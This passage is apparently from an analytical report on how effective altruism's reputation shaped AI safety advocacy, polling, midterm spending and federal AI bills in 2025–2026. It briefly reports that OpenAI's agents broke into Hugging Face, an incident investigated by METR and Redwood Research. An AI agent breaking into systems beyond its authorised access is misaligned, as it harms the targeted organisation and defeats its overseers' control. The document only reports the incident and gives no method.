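Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, was an early Tea Party organiser and managed campaigns for Republican members of Congress. His group launched in June 2025 with a six-figure advertising campaign that tailored its messages to different political audiences, and it also opposed the moratorium. Its donors are hard to identify, so its distance from EA is hard to judge. It is not an ally of Anthropic, though, and in November 2026 it joined other AI safety nonprofits in asking a California court to freeze new models from Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers.

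The Alliance for a Better Future has clearer origins outside EA. According to Littlejohn's *Fighting for a Better Future*, it grew out of a group chat in which conservatives organised against the moratorium in the summer of 2025. They met that September and settled on the slogan "no preemption without protection", meaning that Congress should override state AI laws only if it passed strong protections of its own. The Alliance launched in March 2026 and planned to spend at least eight figures that year. Axios' *New conservative group launches push for tougher AI rules* (2026) lists the Heritage Foundation and the Family Policy Alliance among the group's members but names no donors.

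Littlejohn helped found the Alliance, so he has an interest in presenting it as independent. But conservatives had obvious reasons to oppose the moratorium without prompting from effective altruists. In *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, told Woolf that the moratorium would have undone a child-protection law her legislature had just passed. Littlejohn claims only that the group chat played a "non-trivial role" in the Senate vote.

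The Alliance's priorities are families, workers and national sovereignty. Persuading a state to keep children away from AI companions would be a success for the Alliance, but would do little about the severe risks that concern AI safety advocates.

### Clergy and the superintelligence statement

In May 2025 two evangelical ministers, Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, signed an open letter to Trump about AI. *The Missionaries of AI Doom*, a hostile article in The Dossier, reports that representatives of the Future of Life Institute distributed the letter to journalists. The institute has also offered grants of $30,000 to $300,000 to religious projects on AI and funded Buddhist, Muslim and Christian initiatives. The money may have helped clergy publicise their worries, but the article doesn't show that the funding caused those worries.

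The same article quotes Gerrit Gong, a senior leader of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, who said in October 2025, "We still need effective altruism." He may have meant the words in their ordinary sense, but he evidently didn't think they would put his audience off. Clergy can't point to a law they brought about, and can at most plausibly claim to have made AI risk a more respectable subject among religious conservatives.

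In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public supported it and scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it, as did Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist. Three months later the institute gathered about 90 political, union and religious leaders in New Orleans. They did not know who else was coming until they arrived, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Progressive activists and MAGA figures met in secret over AI fears*, which summarises reporting by The Verge. The organisers deliberately left out the AI industry, whose executives had attended the institute's 2017 conference at Asilomar.

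The meeting produced the Pro-Human AI Declaration, a list of 34 principles that includes criminal liability for executives whose products cause serious harm. Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* names the American Federation of Teachers and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck among the signatories, and reports that the institute was spending $8 million on advertisements in five states. The signatories' politics varied widely, but one organisation with EA roots had convened them. The closest thing to a policy result is the British bill to ban superintelligence, but ControlAI drafted it, not the institute.

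### Humans First

Humans First is the best example for critics who call the new groups a front for EA. Joe Allen, who covered AI for Bannon's *War Room* programme, told Transformer that he began discussing the group with the leaders of the Center for AI Safety in the summer of 2025 (*The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*). Two of the Center's staff incorporated Humans First the following January. NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI* reports that the Center also gave it a start-up loan. The Center had received more than $12 million from Coefficient Giving, according to The Dossier.

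Humans First initially recruited on both the left and the right. In March 2026 David Sacks shared an article by Jordan Schachtel, The Dossier's publisher, which described the group as a Trojan horse for selling EA's ideas to conservatives. A month later Humans First became an exclusively conservative group, chaired by Amy Kremer, who had helped organise the rally near the White House on 6 January 2021. Its progressive staff left to set up their own organisation. Schachtel saw the split as proof that the same donors now had two fronts.

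The people involved reject this account. Allen said nobody had recruited him as a stooge. Kremer told the Washington Examiner (*From effective altruists to MAGA*, 2026) that the left and right worked too differently to share an organisation. She also said Humans First had taken no money from Dustin Moskovitz, and that he had not donated to the Center for several years. The Center replied that the less influence EA had on AI safety, the better.

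That reply is some of the clearest evidence that an EA-funded organisation had come to see its connection to EA as a liability. The Center may also have meant it sincerely, since people can take a donor's money and dislike the donor's movement. The original design of Humans First is some evidence against a plan to deceive conservatives, because a group hiding its progressive donors would have been foolish to put a former organiser from the Sunrise Movement, an anti-Trump climate campaign, on stage at its meetings.

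In May more than 60 Trump supporters, including Bannon, signed a Humans First letter asking the president to examine and approve the most powerful models before their release. This is close to the licensing that Congress had turned against two years earlier. The letter brought the demand to a new audience, which is plausible evidence that AI safety has influenced the political agenda, but not yet policy.

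### Pacing the Frontier and the Stanford Review's charges

The 1,300 AI company employees who called for a slowdown published their letter, "Pacing the Frontier", on 28 July 2026. The nonprofits Encode and Guidelight AI Standards provided organisational support. Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte had introduced the AI Kill Switch Act and the amended FRONTIER Act five days earlier, so the letter did not prompt either bill. It is more likely to have influenced Dario Amodei's September essay, which urged the government and the companies to limit the pace of AI development together. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the essay within hours, but their endorsements did not commit any government to act.

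In October The Stanford Review described the letter as part of a premeditated campaign by effective altruists. Its main evidence was:

- Page Hedley, one of Guidelight's leaders, has had an account on the EA Forum since 2015 and was a director at Longview, an EA-linked adviser to donors;
- the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute both fund Encode;
- effective altruists founded METR and Redwood Research, the two organisations that investigated the Hugging Face break-in;
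- The Wall Street Journal published its interview with Jacob Coxon 18 minutes before he announced his resignation from Anthropic, and Encode's general counsel was among the first to repost the announcement.

The funding links to Encode are real, and Encode itself names both donors. Future of Life Institute's *Encode* (2025) records a grant of $250,000. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended a further $516,000 in 2025, according to *Follow the Power*, a newsletter article by amuse that is also hostile to EA. The Review wrongly says that Jaan Tallinn leads the Future of Life Institute, which Max Tegmark chairs.

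Encode refuses money from AI executives, but this rule doesn't cover major investors in AI companies. Tallinn, the donor associated with the Survival and Flourishing Fund, is one such investor. He led a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021.

Groups can share a donor without following a common plan. The institute published its grant to Encode in February 2025, more than 17 months before the break-in at Hugging Face, and described it as general support. To show that donors coordinated the response, the Review would need messages, shared drafts or grants with conditions. The amuse article concedes that no document shows Tallinn directing a post.

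The evidence of coordination among the advocates themselves is stronger. Encode openly helped with the employees' letter, and somebody must have briefed The Wall Street Journal before Coxon went public, though Coxon could have done that himself, as people who resign in protest often do. Effective altruists did not invent the crisis, since OpenAI and Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in a month before METR and Redwood published their report. But they had people and proposals ready when it came, as successful lobbies usually do.

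The Review prints no reply from Encode or Guidelight. Its strongest point is that the public may mistake groups with the same donors for independent voices. The problem also exists outside EA. As of April 2026, OpenAI was the only funder of the Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition.

### Dropping the EA label

Many people who once called themselves effective altruists now just say they work on AI safety. Khaleej Times describes Amodei as a key figure in EA's early days who now distances himself from it, and according to The Standard's *Effective Altruism*, he says he is not part of the movement. Some local EA groups have taken neutral names while working on the same causes. 80,000 Hours, an EA organisation that gives career advice, used to compare many of the world's problems and now concentrates on AI.

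Shame over FTX could explain these changes, but so could a belief that AI now matters more than anything else. Someone who holds that belief has little need for a movement devoted to choosing between causes. A neutral label also makes it easier to work with a union or a church that finds EA's other ideas strange.

A new organization can hide its leaders' past connections for a while. Nick Beckstead, formerly of the FTX Future Fund, co-founded and led the Secure AI Project, according to Longterm Wiki. That group was among the sponsors of SB 53, which Newsom signed. Newsom may not have known about Beckstead's past or may not have cared about it.

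Determined opponents can easily find advocates' links to effective altruism. The Stanford Review linked METR's founder to the movement through a forum account she had opened in 2014. Dropping the label also lets opponents accuse advocates of hiding something. Zachary Robinson of the Centre for Effective Altruism prefers to be open about the movement because the attacks have made people curious about it.

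### Liability or normal growth

If the scandals had made the old messengers a liability, advocates would likely have started looking for new ones soon after November 2022 or November 2023. Most of the new groups and statements appeared later.

| Messenger | Start | Political situation |
|---|---|---|
| Encode | 2020 | Before either scandal |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | March 2024 | Four months after the OpenAI crisis, with Congress already debating AI |
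| Alliance for Secure AI | June 2025 | Republicans in power; moratorium before the Senate |
| Superintelligence statement | October 2025 | White House advisers beginning to attack EA |
| Humans First | January 2026 | A month after Trump's order against state AI laws |
| Alliance for a Better Future | March 2026 | White House promoting light regulation |
| Pacing the Frontier | July 2026 | A week after news of the Hugging Face break-in |

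Only Americans for Responsible Innovation fits the liability explanation closely. Anyone who wanted to influence Washington in 2025 needed conservative allies, whatever they thought of EA's reputation. The Bull Moose Project, a conservative group, complained that the EA movement had hired half a dozen Republican-connected lobbyists and firms for "cover", but ordinary companies also hire lobbyists from the party in power.

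Other campaigns against the AI industry have formed around separate concerns. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* describes parents worried about chatbots, workers worried about their jobs and residents who don't want data centres nearby. Some of these people dismiss warnings of extinction as industry hype, while some AI safety advocates think complaints about data centres' water use are greatly exaggerated. These disagreements make it unlikely that a single network scripts all of these groups' messages.

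Old messengers can also be a liability for reasons unrelated to the scandals. Holly Elmore, who runs the protest group PauseAI US, told Shapira that Yudkowsky's public behaviour damages the cause's reputation and makes her own work harder (*Holly Elmore Picks a FIGHT With Eliezer Yudkowsky!?*). But Yudkowsky can still persuade people. Mowshowitz reports that Representative Greg Casar came to worry about extinction after reading the book Yudkowsky wrote with Nate Soares.

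Internal documents would be better evidence than dates. The most useful would be the Center for AI Safety's messages to Allen from the summer of 2025. If the Center told Allen that conservatives won't trust a group with EA money, that would support the liability explanation. The Center was probably just adapting to an election if it mentioned only that Republicans control Congress. Grant applications would also help, because founders have to explain to donors why a new organisation is necessary.

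### How an experiment could test the messenger

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that isolates the effect of EA's name on support for AI policy. A good one would show randomly chosen groups of people the same proposal and vary only what each group is told about its backers. It should include a version that mentions a billionaire donor but not EA, because many people distrust billionaires in general.

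Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of people support a testing law when told nothing about its backers, 52% when told that a billionaire funds them, and 50% when told that the billionaire is an effective altruist.

effect of the EA label = 50 − 52 = −2 points

Comparing the EA version only with the first group would give a difference of −10 points, most of which is unrelated to EA. Researchers can't use the Alliance for Secure AI's advertisements to answer the question, because the message varied along with the audience. They should also test congressional staff, who are more likely than voters to have heard of EA and who help decide which groups get a meeting.

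## Public support for regulation

Neither scandal seems to have made Americans less worried about AI. Concern rose sharply in the months after FTX collapsed and barely changed after the OpenAI crisis, and large majorities still wanted safety rules in 2025 and 2026. But federal AI policy changed greatly over those years while opinion stayed much the same, so public support probably did little to protect AI safety advocates in Washington.

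### Opinion before and after the scandals

Several polls have repeated questions about AI, which makes it possible to measure changes in opinion. Pew Research Center (2026) has asked since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more excited or more concerned. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports another Pew survey that repeated a question about regulation. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) covers questions about harm and jobs first asked in 2023. Reuters' *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously* and an Associated Press poll quoted in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* both compare 2026 with 2025.

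| Answer | Latest sample | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life (Pew Research Center) | 3,488 adults | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| AI will lead to fewer US jobs over 20 years (Pew Research Center) | 3,488 adults | – | – | 64% | – | 71% |
| Little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively (Gottfried and colleagues) | 5,119 adults | – | – | 62% | – | 67% |
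| AI does more harm than good (Gallup) | US adults | – | 40% | – | 31% | 39% |
| AI will reduce the number of US jobs over 10 years (Gallup) | US adults | – | 75% | 75% | 73% | 79% |
| AI could get out of control and risk humanity's future (Reuters) | Registered voters | – | – | – | About the same as 2026 | 62% |
| Extremely or very concerned about AI's effect on the environment (Common Dreams) | Democrats | – | – | – | About half | About two-thirds |

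Filling the gaps with similar questions from other pollsters can create trends that don't exist. In February 2026, 63% of people told Pew that AI was advancing too quickly. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that 71% told The Economist and YouGov in May that its development was too fast. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) puts the figure at 64% in a September poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. The rise and fall in these figures may not reflect changes in public alarm, because question design can also affect them. Pew, for example, let people answer "not sure", and 16% did.

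Pew's first question is the most useful for judging the effect of the scandals. Pew's December 2022 survey began a month after FTX filed for bankruptcy and 12 days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. It found that 38% were more concerned than excited, almost the same as the 37% who had answered a slightly different version that way a year earlier. The figure rose to 52% by early August 2023 and was 51% in August 2024, nine months after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman.

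If FTX had led the public to dismiss warnings about AI, concern should have fallen or at least grown slowly in 2023. ChatGPT could have hidden some of the damage by raising concern for other reasons, but it is unlikely to have hidden much. The small changes since 2023 could easily be sampling error.

Gallup's figures fit the damage claim a little better. The share who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, after both scandals. But people were also becoming more familiar with AI, and the disasters predicted in 2023 headlines had not happened. The share was back at 39% in 2026, when White House advisers were attacking effective altruism (EA) more openly than ever.

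### Could EA's reputation have moved mass opinion?

EA stigma can change someone's view of AI policy directly only if that person has heard of EA and connects it with the policy. The most it could reduce public support is therefore:

largest fall in support = share who have heard of EA × share of those who change their minds because of it

If 10% of adults had heard of effective altruism and a fifth of them stopped supporting AI regulation because of it, support would fall by 2 percentage points, which is less than the 2.9-point margin of error in the AP-NORC poll. For support to fall by 10 points, everyone who had heard of effective altruism would have to stop supporting regulation.

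These numbers are invented, but awareness of EA was probably low. Matt's view that outsiders barely know the movement exists is plausible, because news outlets were still explaining the idea from the beginning in the autumn of 2026, nearly four years after FTX failed. Many of the people who did know of EA had learned about it from the fraud and may have had a poor opinion of it, but a bad reputation among so few people can't change national opinion much.

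A good survey would ask people whether they had heard of EA and then ask them to describe it, because respondents often claim to recognise unfamiliar names. Attacks on EA can also affect people who have never heard of it, for example when a politician says that billionaires are paying for "doomer" propaganda.

About ten days after Trump's officials began attacking EA by name, most Republicans still disagreed with the president about the pace of AI. Labow reports that 54% of Republicans and 76% of Democrats thought AI was developing too quickly, based on AP-NORC interviews from 24 to 28 September 2026. Some Republicans may have changed their minds between the start of the attacks and the interviews.

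### How much the wording matters

Estimates of how many Americans fear extinction vary widely with the question. *NEW POLL* (Jain, 2026) reports that in a survey that ended on 3 June 2026, 27% of registered voters considered human extinction because of AI likely. In mid-September, 63% of respondents told Politico's pollster that there was at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. *Poll* (The Blaze, 2026) reports that 17% thought this almost certain, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. At the end of the month, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) reported that 73% of respondents were concerned about a threat to human survival.

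Events between June and September could explain part of the difference. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and Politico's pollster surveyed 2,064 adults from 13 to 15 September, just after Jacob Coxon's resignation and Dario Amodei's essay on slowing down. But someone who thinks extinction is unlikely can still call it a moderate risk or be concerned about it, so the 63% is not the share of Americans who expect AI to kill them.

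Acquiescence, survey researchers' term for people's tendency to agree with whatever a question proposes, also affects questions about policy. Demand Progress' *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025), a poll for a progressive campaign group, asked whether AI "could be used in ways that are dangerous" in the next few years, with weapons of mass destruction and blackmail as examples. Given the options yes, no and unsure, 63% chose yes. But agreeing commits a person to very little, because almost any technology could be used dangerously.

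Asking people to choose between two policies reduces this problem. In 2025 Gallup asked whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development, or develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 80% chose the rules and 9% chose speed. Gallup ran the poll with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that wants America to win the technology race with China, so the result is hard to dismiss as an AI safety group's publicity.

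That 80% does not measure support for AI safety advocates' proposals. The question combined safety with data security, so someone worried only about identity theft had good reason to choose the rules. It also asked about maintaining rules in general, without naming a specific rule or its cost. In another survey, 41% said federal regulation would not go far enough and 27% said it would go too far, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Many of the rest were unsure.

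Poll sponsors who want a particular law can get higher support for it by choosing the alternative that respondents are offered. The AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours regulation, found 73% support for compulsory safety measures combined with government approval before release. Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds* reports that 7% preferred the other option, a system with no rules for developers, and that 20% were unsure. A respondent who wanted ordinary liability law or a disclosure rule had no obvious answer to choose.

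Support for a pause shows a similar pattern. Just under two-thirds of adults in a survey for the Future of Life Institute (2025) supported an immediate pause until developers proved advanced AI safe. A year later, when Politico's pollster offered continued development as an alternative, 48% wanted a pause and 31% did not. The fall was almost certainly due more to the wording than to growing confidence in AI, since the second poll followed a summer of alarming news.

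Opponents of regulation can also use wording to shift opinion. In a poll by America's New Majority Project, a conservative group, support for developing AI as quickly as possible rose by 14 points, to 33%, after people considered the threat of China leading the world in AI, though half still preferred limits. This comparison is unusually informative because the same people answered the same question twice.

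A poll could describe California's SB 1047 accurately and still favour either side. A supporter could ask whether companies should test their most powerful models for catastrophic risks before releasing them, while an opponent could ask about a new state board and fines of up to 10% of the cost of a model's computing power. Most respondents would know nothing else about the bill, so a legislator shown a favourable poll would want to know how much of that support would remain after opponents advertised against it.

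### Jobs, data centres and catastrophe

People worry about both catastrophe and everyday harm. About 80% of adults in the AP-NORC poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many said the same about protecting workers. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) quotes Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver whose main fear was losing his job to self-driving trucks, but who also brought up *The Terminator*.

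When polls ask about both, more people worry about AI's effect on jobs than about extinction. In Reuters/Ipsos polling in October 2026, 84% of registered voters called AI a threat to American workers, and 62% thought it could get out of control and endanger humanity. That June, 53% of Americans feared that AI could put someone in their household out of work (Reuters, *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out*, 2026). *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026) reports that 63% of voters thought AI hurt privacy and 56% thought it hurt job creation.

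One survey suggests a larger role for loss of control. Just Capital (2026) asked Americans who supported a pause what they most wanted addressed during it. About 21% chose data privacy and 20% chose safety, which included loss of control and AI causing harm. Only 10% chose jobs, while 23% named no specific concern. Because the respondents already supported a pause, they were probably more worried about safety than the average American.

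Concern about data centres leads some people to support regulation even though they may have no opinion about superintelligence. About 60% of voters supported limits on new data centres in an Associated Press poll quoted by Common Dreams. Child safety also drives some of the demand for rules, judging by the parents and conservatives who have campaigned for them, but these figures don't show how much. Politicians can respond to all these concerns without adopting any proposal from AI safety advocates.

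### Why majorities didn't get their way

AI had low salience, meaning that most voters cared more about other issues. In Jain's June survey, only 6% listed AI among their top two issues. 25% of all voters thought extinction was likely but left AI out of their top two, and they were nearly everyone who thought it likely. A representative who ignored their fears had little reason to expect them to base their votes on AI.

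AI became more prominent during the following months. A Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September found that 69% had followed the news that leading AI companies were calling for a slowdown. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 55% thought slowing down would be good and 13% thought it bad. By October Reuters was describing AI as a significant campaign issue. None of these figures comes from repeating Jain's question, so they can't show how far AI rose among voters' priorities.

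The November exit polls don't settle this either. NBC's poll asked voters to choose the country's most important problem from six options that did not include AI, so anyone who voted entirely on AI had to pick something else. Adevărul's *Doi din trei americani dezaprobă activitatea lui Trump* (2026), a Romanian report, gives the results as 39% for the economy, 33% for the state of democracy, 14% for immigration, 8% for health care, 4% for foreign policy and 3% for crime.

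Data centres were a major factor for more than half of voters, though not the most important issue, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). Large majorities opposed having one built in their community. This is good evidence that AI had become a local political problem, but opposition to a nearby data centre doesn't show support for testing frontier models.

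Voters who cared about AI also had no obvious party to reward. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. In Pew's February survey, two-thirds of adults had little or no confidence that the government could regulate AI effectively. Those doubts make it easier for a bill's opponents to persuade people who want regulation that the bill won't work.

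### Did steady opinion limit the damage?

Public opinion can't explain the main changes in federal policy. Between August 2024 and June 2025, the share of people who told Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI went from 51% to 50%. During those ten months, Trump won an election, revoked the reporting rule for frontier developers and renamed the American testing institute. In Gallup's 2025 survey, 80% wanted safety rules, but the government did not restore the reporting rule.

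Public opinion also does little to explain which states passed frontier-AI laws. Stanford HAI reports that in all 50 states, more people worried about too little AI regulation than about too much. California, New York and Illinois passed their laws because of other factors, such as their legislators, their governors or the campaigns for the bills.

The best evidence that public support protected AI safety's political influence is the Senate's vote in July 2025 to reject a moratorium on state AI regulation. The moratorium's opponents appealed to familiar worries and had little reason to fear that voters would punish them. But governors and state attorneys general also opposed the moratorium, and separating their influence from the public's would require senators' private polling or the letters they received that week.

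Steady public opinion therefore seems mostly to have coexisted with the political losses. But it left advocates with a popular cause that most voters probably didn't associate with EA, and this became more valuable in 2026, when AI incidents gave politicians a reason to pay attention.

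## Elections and Congress during the 2026 campaign against effective altruism

In September 2026, Trump administration officials attacked effective altruism (EA) more openly than at any time since FTX collapsed. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had already lost a chance to meet the president, possibly in part because of EA. But reporters attributed the failure of AI safety bills in Congress that autumn to other causes, and candidates backed by AI safety donors did fairly well in the November midterms.

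### The attacks and the memo

The same week Trump called fears of AI a hoax, the Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. Emil Michael, one of the department's under secretaries, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology, Scribner reported. *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) described the administration as casting effective altruists as the enemy.

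The following week, a memo attacking EA began circulating in the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO*, report that its author was a Trump political adviser who doesn't work at the White House. The adviser called EA a fringe, cultish movement that had "built the AI-doom pipeline" and valued foreigners above citizens and shrimp above families. He or she named Amodei and his sister Daniela among the people who had built the EA network. Daniela's husband, Holden Karnofsky, once ran Open Philanthropy.

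The memo mentioned Sam Bankman-Fried, but its main complaints were about abortion, veganism, animals and rights for "digital minds". Its author could have written almost all of it even if FTX had been an honest company, which weakens the memo as evidence that reputational damage reduced the political influence of AI safety. The fraud may still have made EA easier to attack.

Trump's allies also had a more immediate reason to attack EA. Forlini describes their culture-war attacks as a way to discredit wider anxiety about AI before it leads to legislation. EA was a convenient target because about 70% of its members lean left, according to a 2024 survey on its own forum, and some have argued for open borders.

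Some Democrats dislike EA too. A Democratic donor who had invested in an AI company told Curi and Caputo that effective altruists' beliefs were "crazy" and dangerous. The donor had money at stake, but the remark suggests that some of the stigma would remain even if Democrats won control of Congress.

### "A little too weird"

The clearest evidence of lost access is a proposed meeting between Amodei and Trump that did not happen. Some of Anthropic's staff asked about it months before the memo, but White House officials advised against it because "Dario's a little too weird" for the president, a senior official told Curi and Caputo. Few of the complaints about EA from earlier years include a specific request, a refusal and a reason.

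White House advisers had been criticising the EA lobby since October 2025, so the officials very likely knew about Amodei's ties to it. They may have thought him weird because of ideas they associated with EA. But they had at least three other possible reasons to keep him away:

- Anthropic had fallen out with the Pentagon earlier in 2026 over the limits it placed on military use of its Claude models.
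- The White House and its allies thought the company employed too many Democrats, Biden-era liberals and "strange Californians".
- They may simply have expected Trump to dislike Amodei's manner.

The Pentagon dispute is difficult to separate from EA because Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth linked the two. According to Forlini, Hegseth accused EA of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to strong-arm the military into submission. His underlying objection seems to have been that a supplier wanted to restrict how the armed forces used its product. A company with no EA ties that insisted on the same limits would probably have angered him just as much.

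The date of Anthropic's request would help to separate these causes. If the staff asked before the Pentagon dispute began, the dispute can't explain the refusal, and EA becomes a more likely cause. The dispute alone would probably be enough to explain the refusal of a later request. The official said only that the request was made "months ago".

The official called Amodei weird rather than blaming EA, although blaming EA had become easy and even fashionable in the administration by late September. This is slight evidence that EA was not the main reason.

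Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis had all called for slower AI development, yet Musk sat next to Trump at a White House lunch on 29 September. Warning about AI was therefore not enough to get someone shut out. Amodei had closer ties to EA than Musk did, but he had also quarrelled with the Pentagon and hired people from Biden's administration, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of EA.

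AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that Amodei attended the same lunch, five days after the memo became public. He had therefore regained some access to the president, though his staff had wanted a private meeting and he shared the lunch with more than a dozen executives. A non-profit with the same reputation might have found it harder to regain access, because the White House needs the leading AI companies more than it needs their critics.

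EA probably contributed to the refusal, but the Pentagon dispute and distrust of Democrats may well have mattered more.

### Counting the election money

Amodei and Anthropic also fund Public First, which ran the largest election campaign by AI safety advocates. It supports candidates who want stricter AI rules and was co-founded by Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation. Its main rival was Leading the Future, the super PAC network backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

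The table combines election results from NDTV Profit with fundraising figures that Scripps News reported in late September.

| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Money raised by late September | $80 million, half of it from Anthropic | $125 million |
| Money spent on the midterms | Over $63 million, by its own count | At least $54 million |
| Candidates for Congress it supported | 17 | 48 |
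| Winners | 10 | 41, with two races still uncalled |

Published totals differ partly because some count money raised and others count money spent. Leading the Future said early in the campaign that it had $140 million in commitments, but it seems to have spent less than half of that on the midterms. The Scripps figure for its rival covers Public First Action, but the group's own total may also include spending by affiliated committees.

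Axios gave a lower figure of $48 million for AI safety money on 14 October. If it was counting the same spending, Public First would have needed to spend about $15 million more by election day on 3 November. That is plausible, because campaigns often spend heavily at the end and the group had already raised enough. If Axios counted a different set of groups, the two totals can't be compared. Election filings that list each payment by date and committee would show which is the case.

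### Why win rates don't measure influence

Leading the Future's candidates won 85% of the time and Public First's won 59%. The difference says little about which group had more influence, because Leading the Future supported many candidates in safe seats. An estimate of its effect has to subtract the victories those candidates would have won anyway:

extra wins = actual wins − wins expected without the group's money

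Suppose, using made-up numbers, that each candidate Leading the Future backed had an 85% chance of winning without its help, and each candidate Public First backed had a 50% chance.

Leading the Future: 41 − (48 × 0.85) = 0.2 extra wins

Public First: 10 − (17 × 0.50) = 1.5 extra wins

The group with the lower win rate would then have changed more results, although luck could easily account for a difference of one or two seats.

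Winning candidates may not support their backers' policies. The super PAC Leading the Future spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, Florida's new Republican governor, who then supported state AI rules that the group's funders opposed. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the group's largest beneficiaries, wants federal guardrails on AI. Such politicians may still listen to a super PAC that backed them, which could help it block or weaken a bill.

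Leading the Future's best-known success was the June primary in upper Manhattan, where it spent $8 million against Alex Bores, the Assembly sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, and he lost. Bores blamed AI "oligarchs", according to Scripps News. But Public First spent $15 million supporting him, nearly twice what its opponents spent, so a lack of money on his side doesn't explain the defeat.

His loss could have made other politicians afraid to support AI regulation, but it also hurt the group that opposed him. OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman withdrew a planned $25 million donation, and the investor Ron Conway later distanced himself from the network.

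Public First's successes should also count for less, because Democrats did well almost everywhere. The Straits Times' *US midterms* attributed Republican losses to the cost of living, the war in Iran and the usual midterm penalty for a president's party. Some of the Democrats Public First backed would have won without any AI money. The swing towards Democrats probably also helped defeat Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina on whom Leading the Future had spent more than $4.1 million.

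Primaries are slightly more informative, since a national swing between parties can't decide a contest within one party. Representative Valerie Foushee, one of Public First's main beneficiaries, narrowly won her North Carolina primary. The group's money may have made the difference, though her local reputation and who she ran against could have mattered more.

San Francisco elected Scott Wiener to the House in 2026, two years after opponents of SB 1047 publicised his links to effective altruists. Those links did not prevent him from winning, but they may have lost him some votes. A better test of the effect of EA stigma would compare the vote shares of candidates whom opponents attacked over EA with those of similar candidates in the same party.

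### Why the federal bills stalled

Members of Congress proposed much stronger rules in 2026 than they had in 2025. On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that would have gone to as many as eight House committees. They split it up, and 11 bills cleared the Science Committee in July (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). None had reached the House floor by mid-September. The main safety rules went into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act.

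Senate Majority Leader John Thune worked on a bill with Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that the bill would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. Under the bill, the government could block the release of certain unsafe models, and companies could challenge the decision in court.

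| Proposal | Main safety provisions | Reported obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Risk plans, incident reports, independent review; an emergency power to suspend a dangerous model | Would override many state laws for three years |
| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar's draft | A duty to prevent catastrophic risks; a power to block releases | Disputes over testing, the strength of the rules and state laws |
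| Senator Mark Warner's bill | Access for a federal safety board at least 45 days before release; enforceable standards | Cruz objected |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The ability to shut models down; a federal power to order it | Not enough support |

The FRONTIER Act's emergency power, described in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), goes further than anything in the state laws on frontier models. AI safety advocates had spent years asking for a way to stop a dangerous model, so the power's inclusion in a bipartisan bill is a gain for them in setting Congress's agenda.

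The Senate talks lost momentum before the main attacks on EA. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) forecast a bill as early as the following week. A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported disputes over how far the rules should go and concerns from Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee. The Defense Department's post and Trump's "hoax" remark came the following week.

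Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) lists several causes of the wider stalemate, and EA is not among them. Neither party had agreed on a plan, and Trump opposed restrictions. Speaker Mike Johnson said that warnings of human extinction were overstated and that a moratorium would help China. Cantwell opposed overriding state laws if the federal standard was too weak.

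Some AI safety advocates opposed the FRONTIER Act because it would override state laws. EA's reputation didn't force them to do so, and their opposition made it even harder to pass a federal law, though they may have been right to protect state rules that were already in force.

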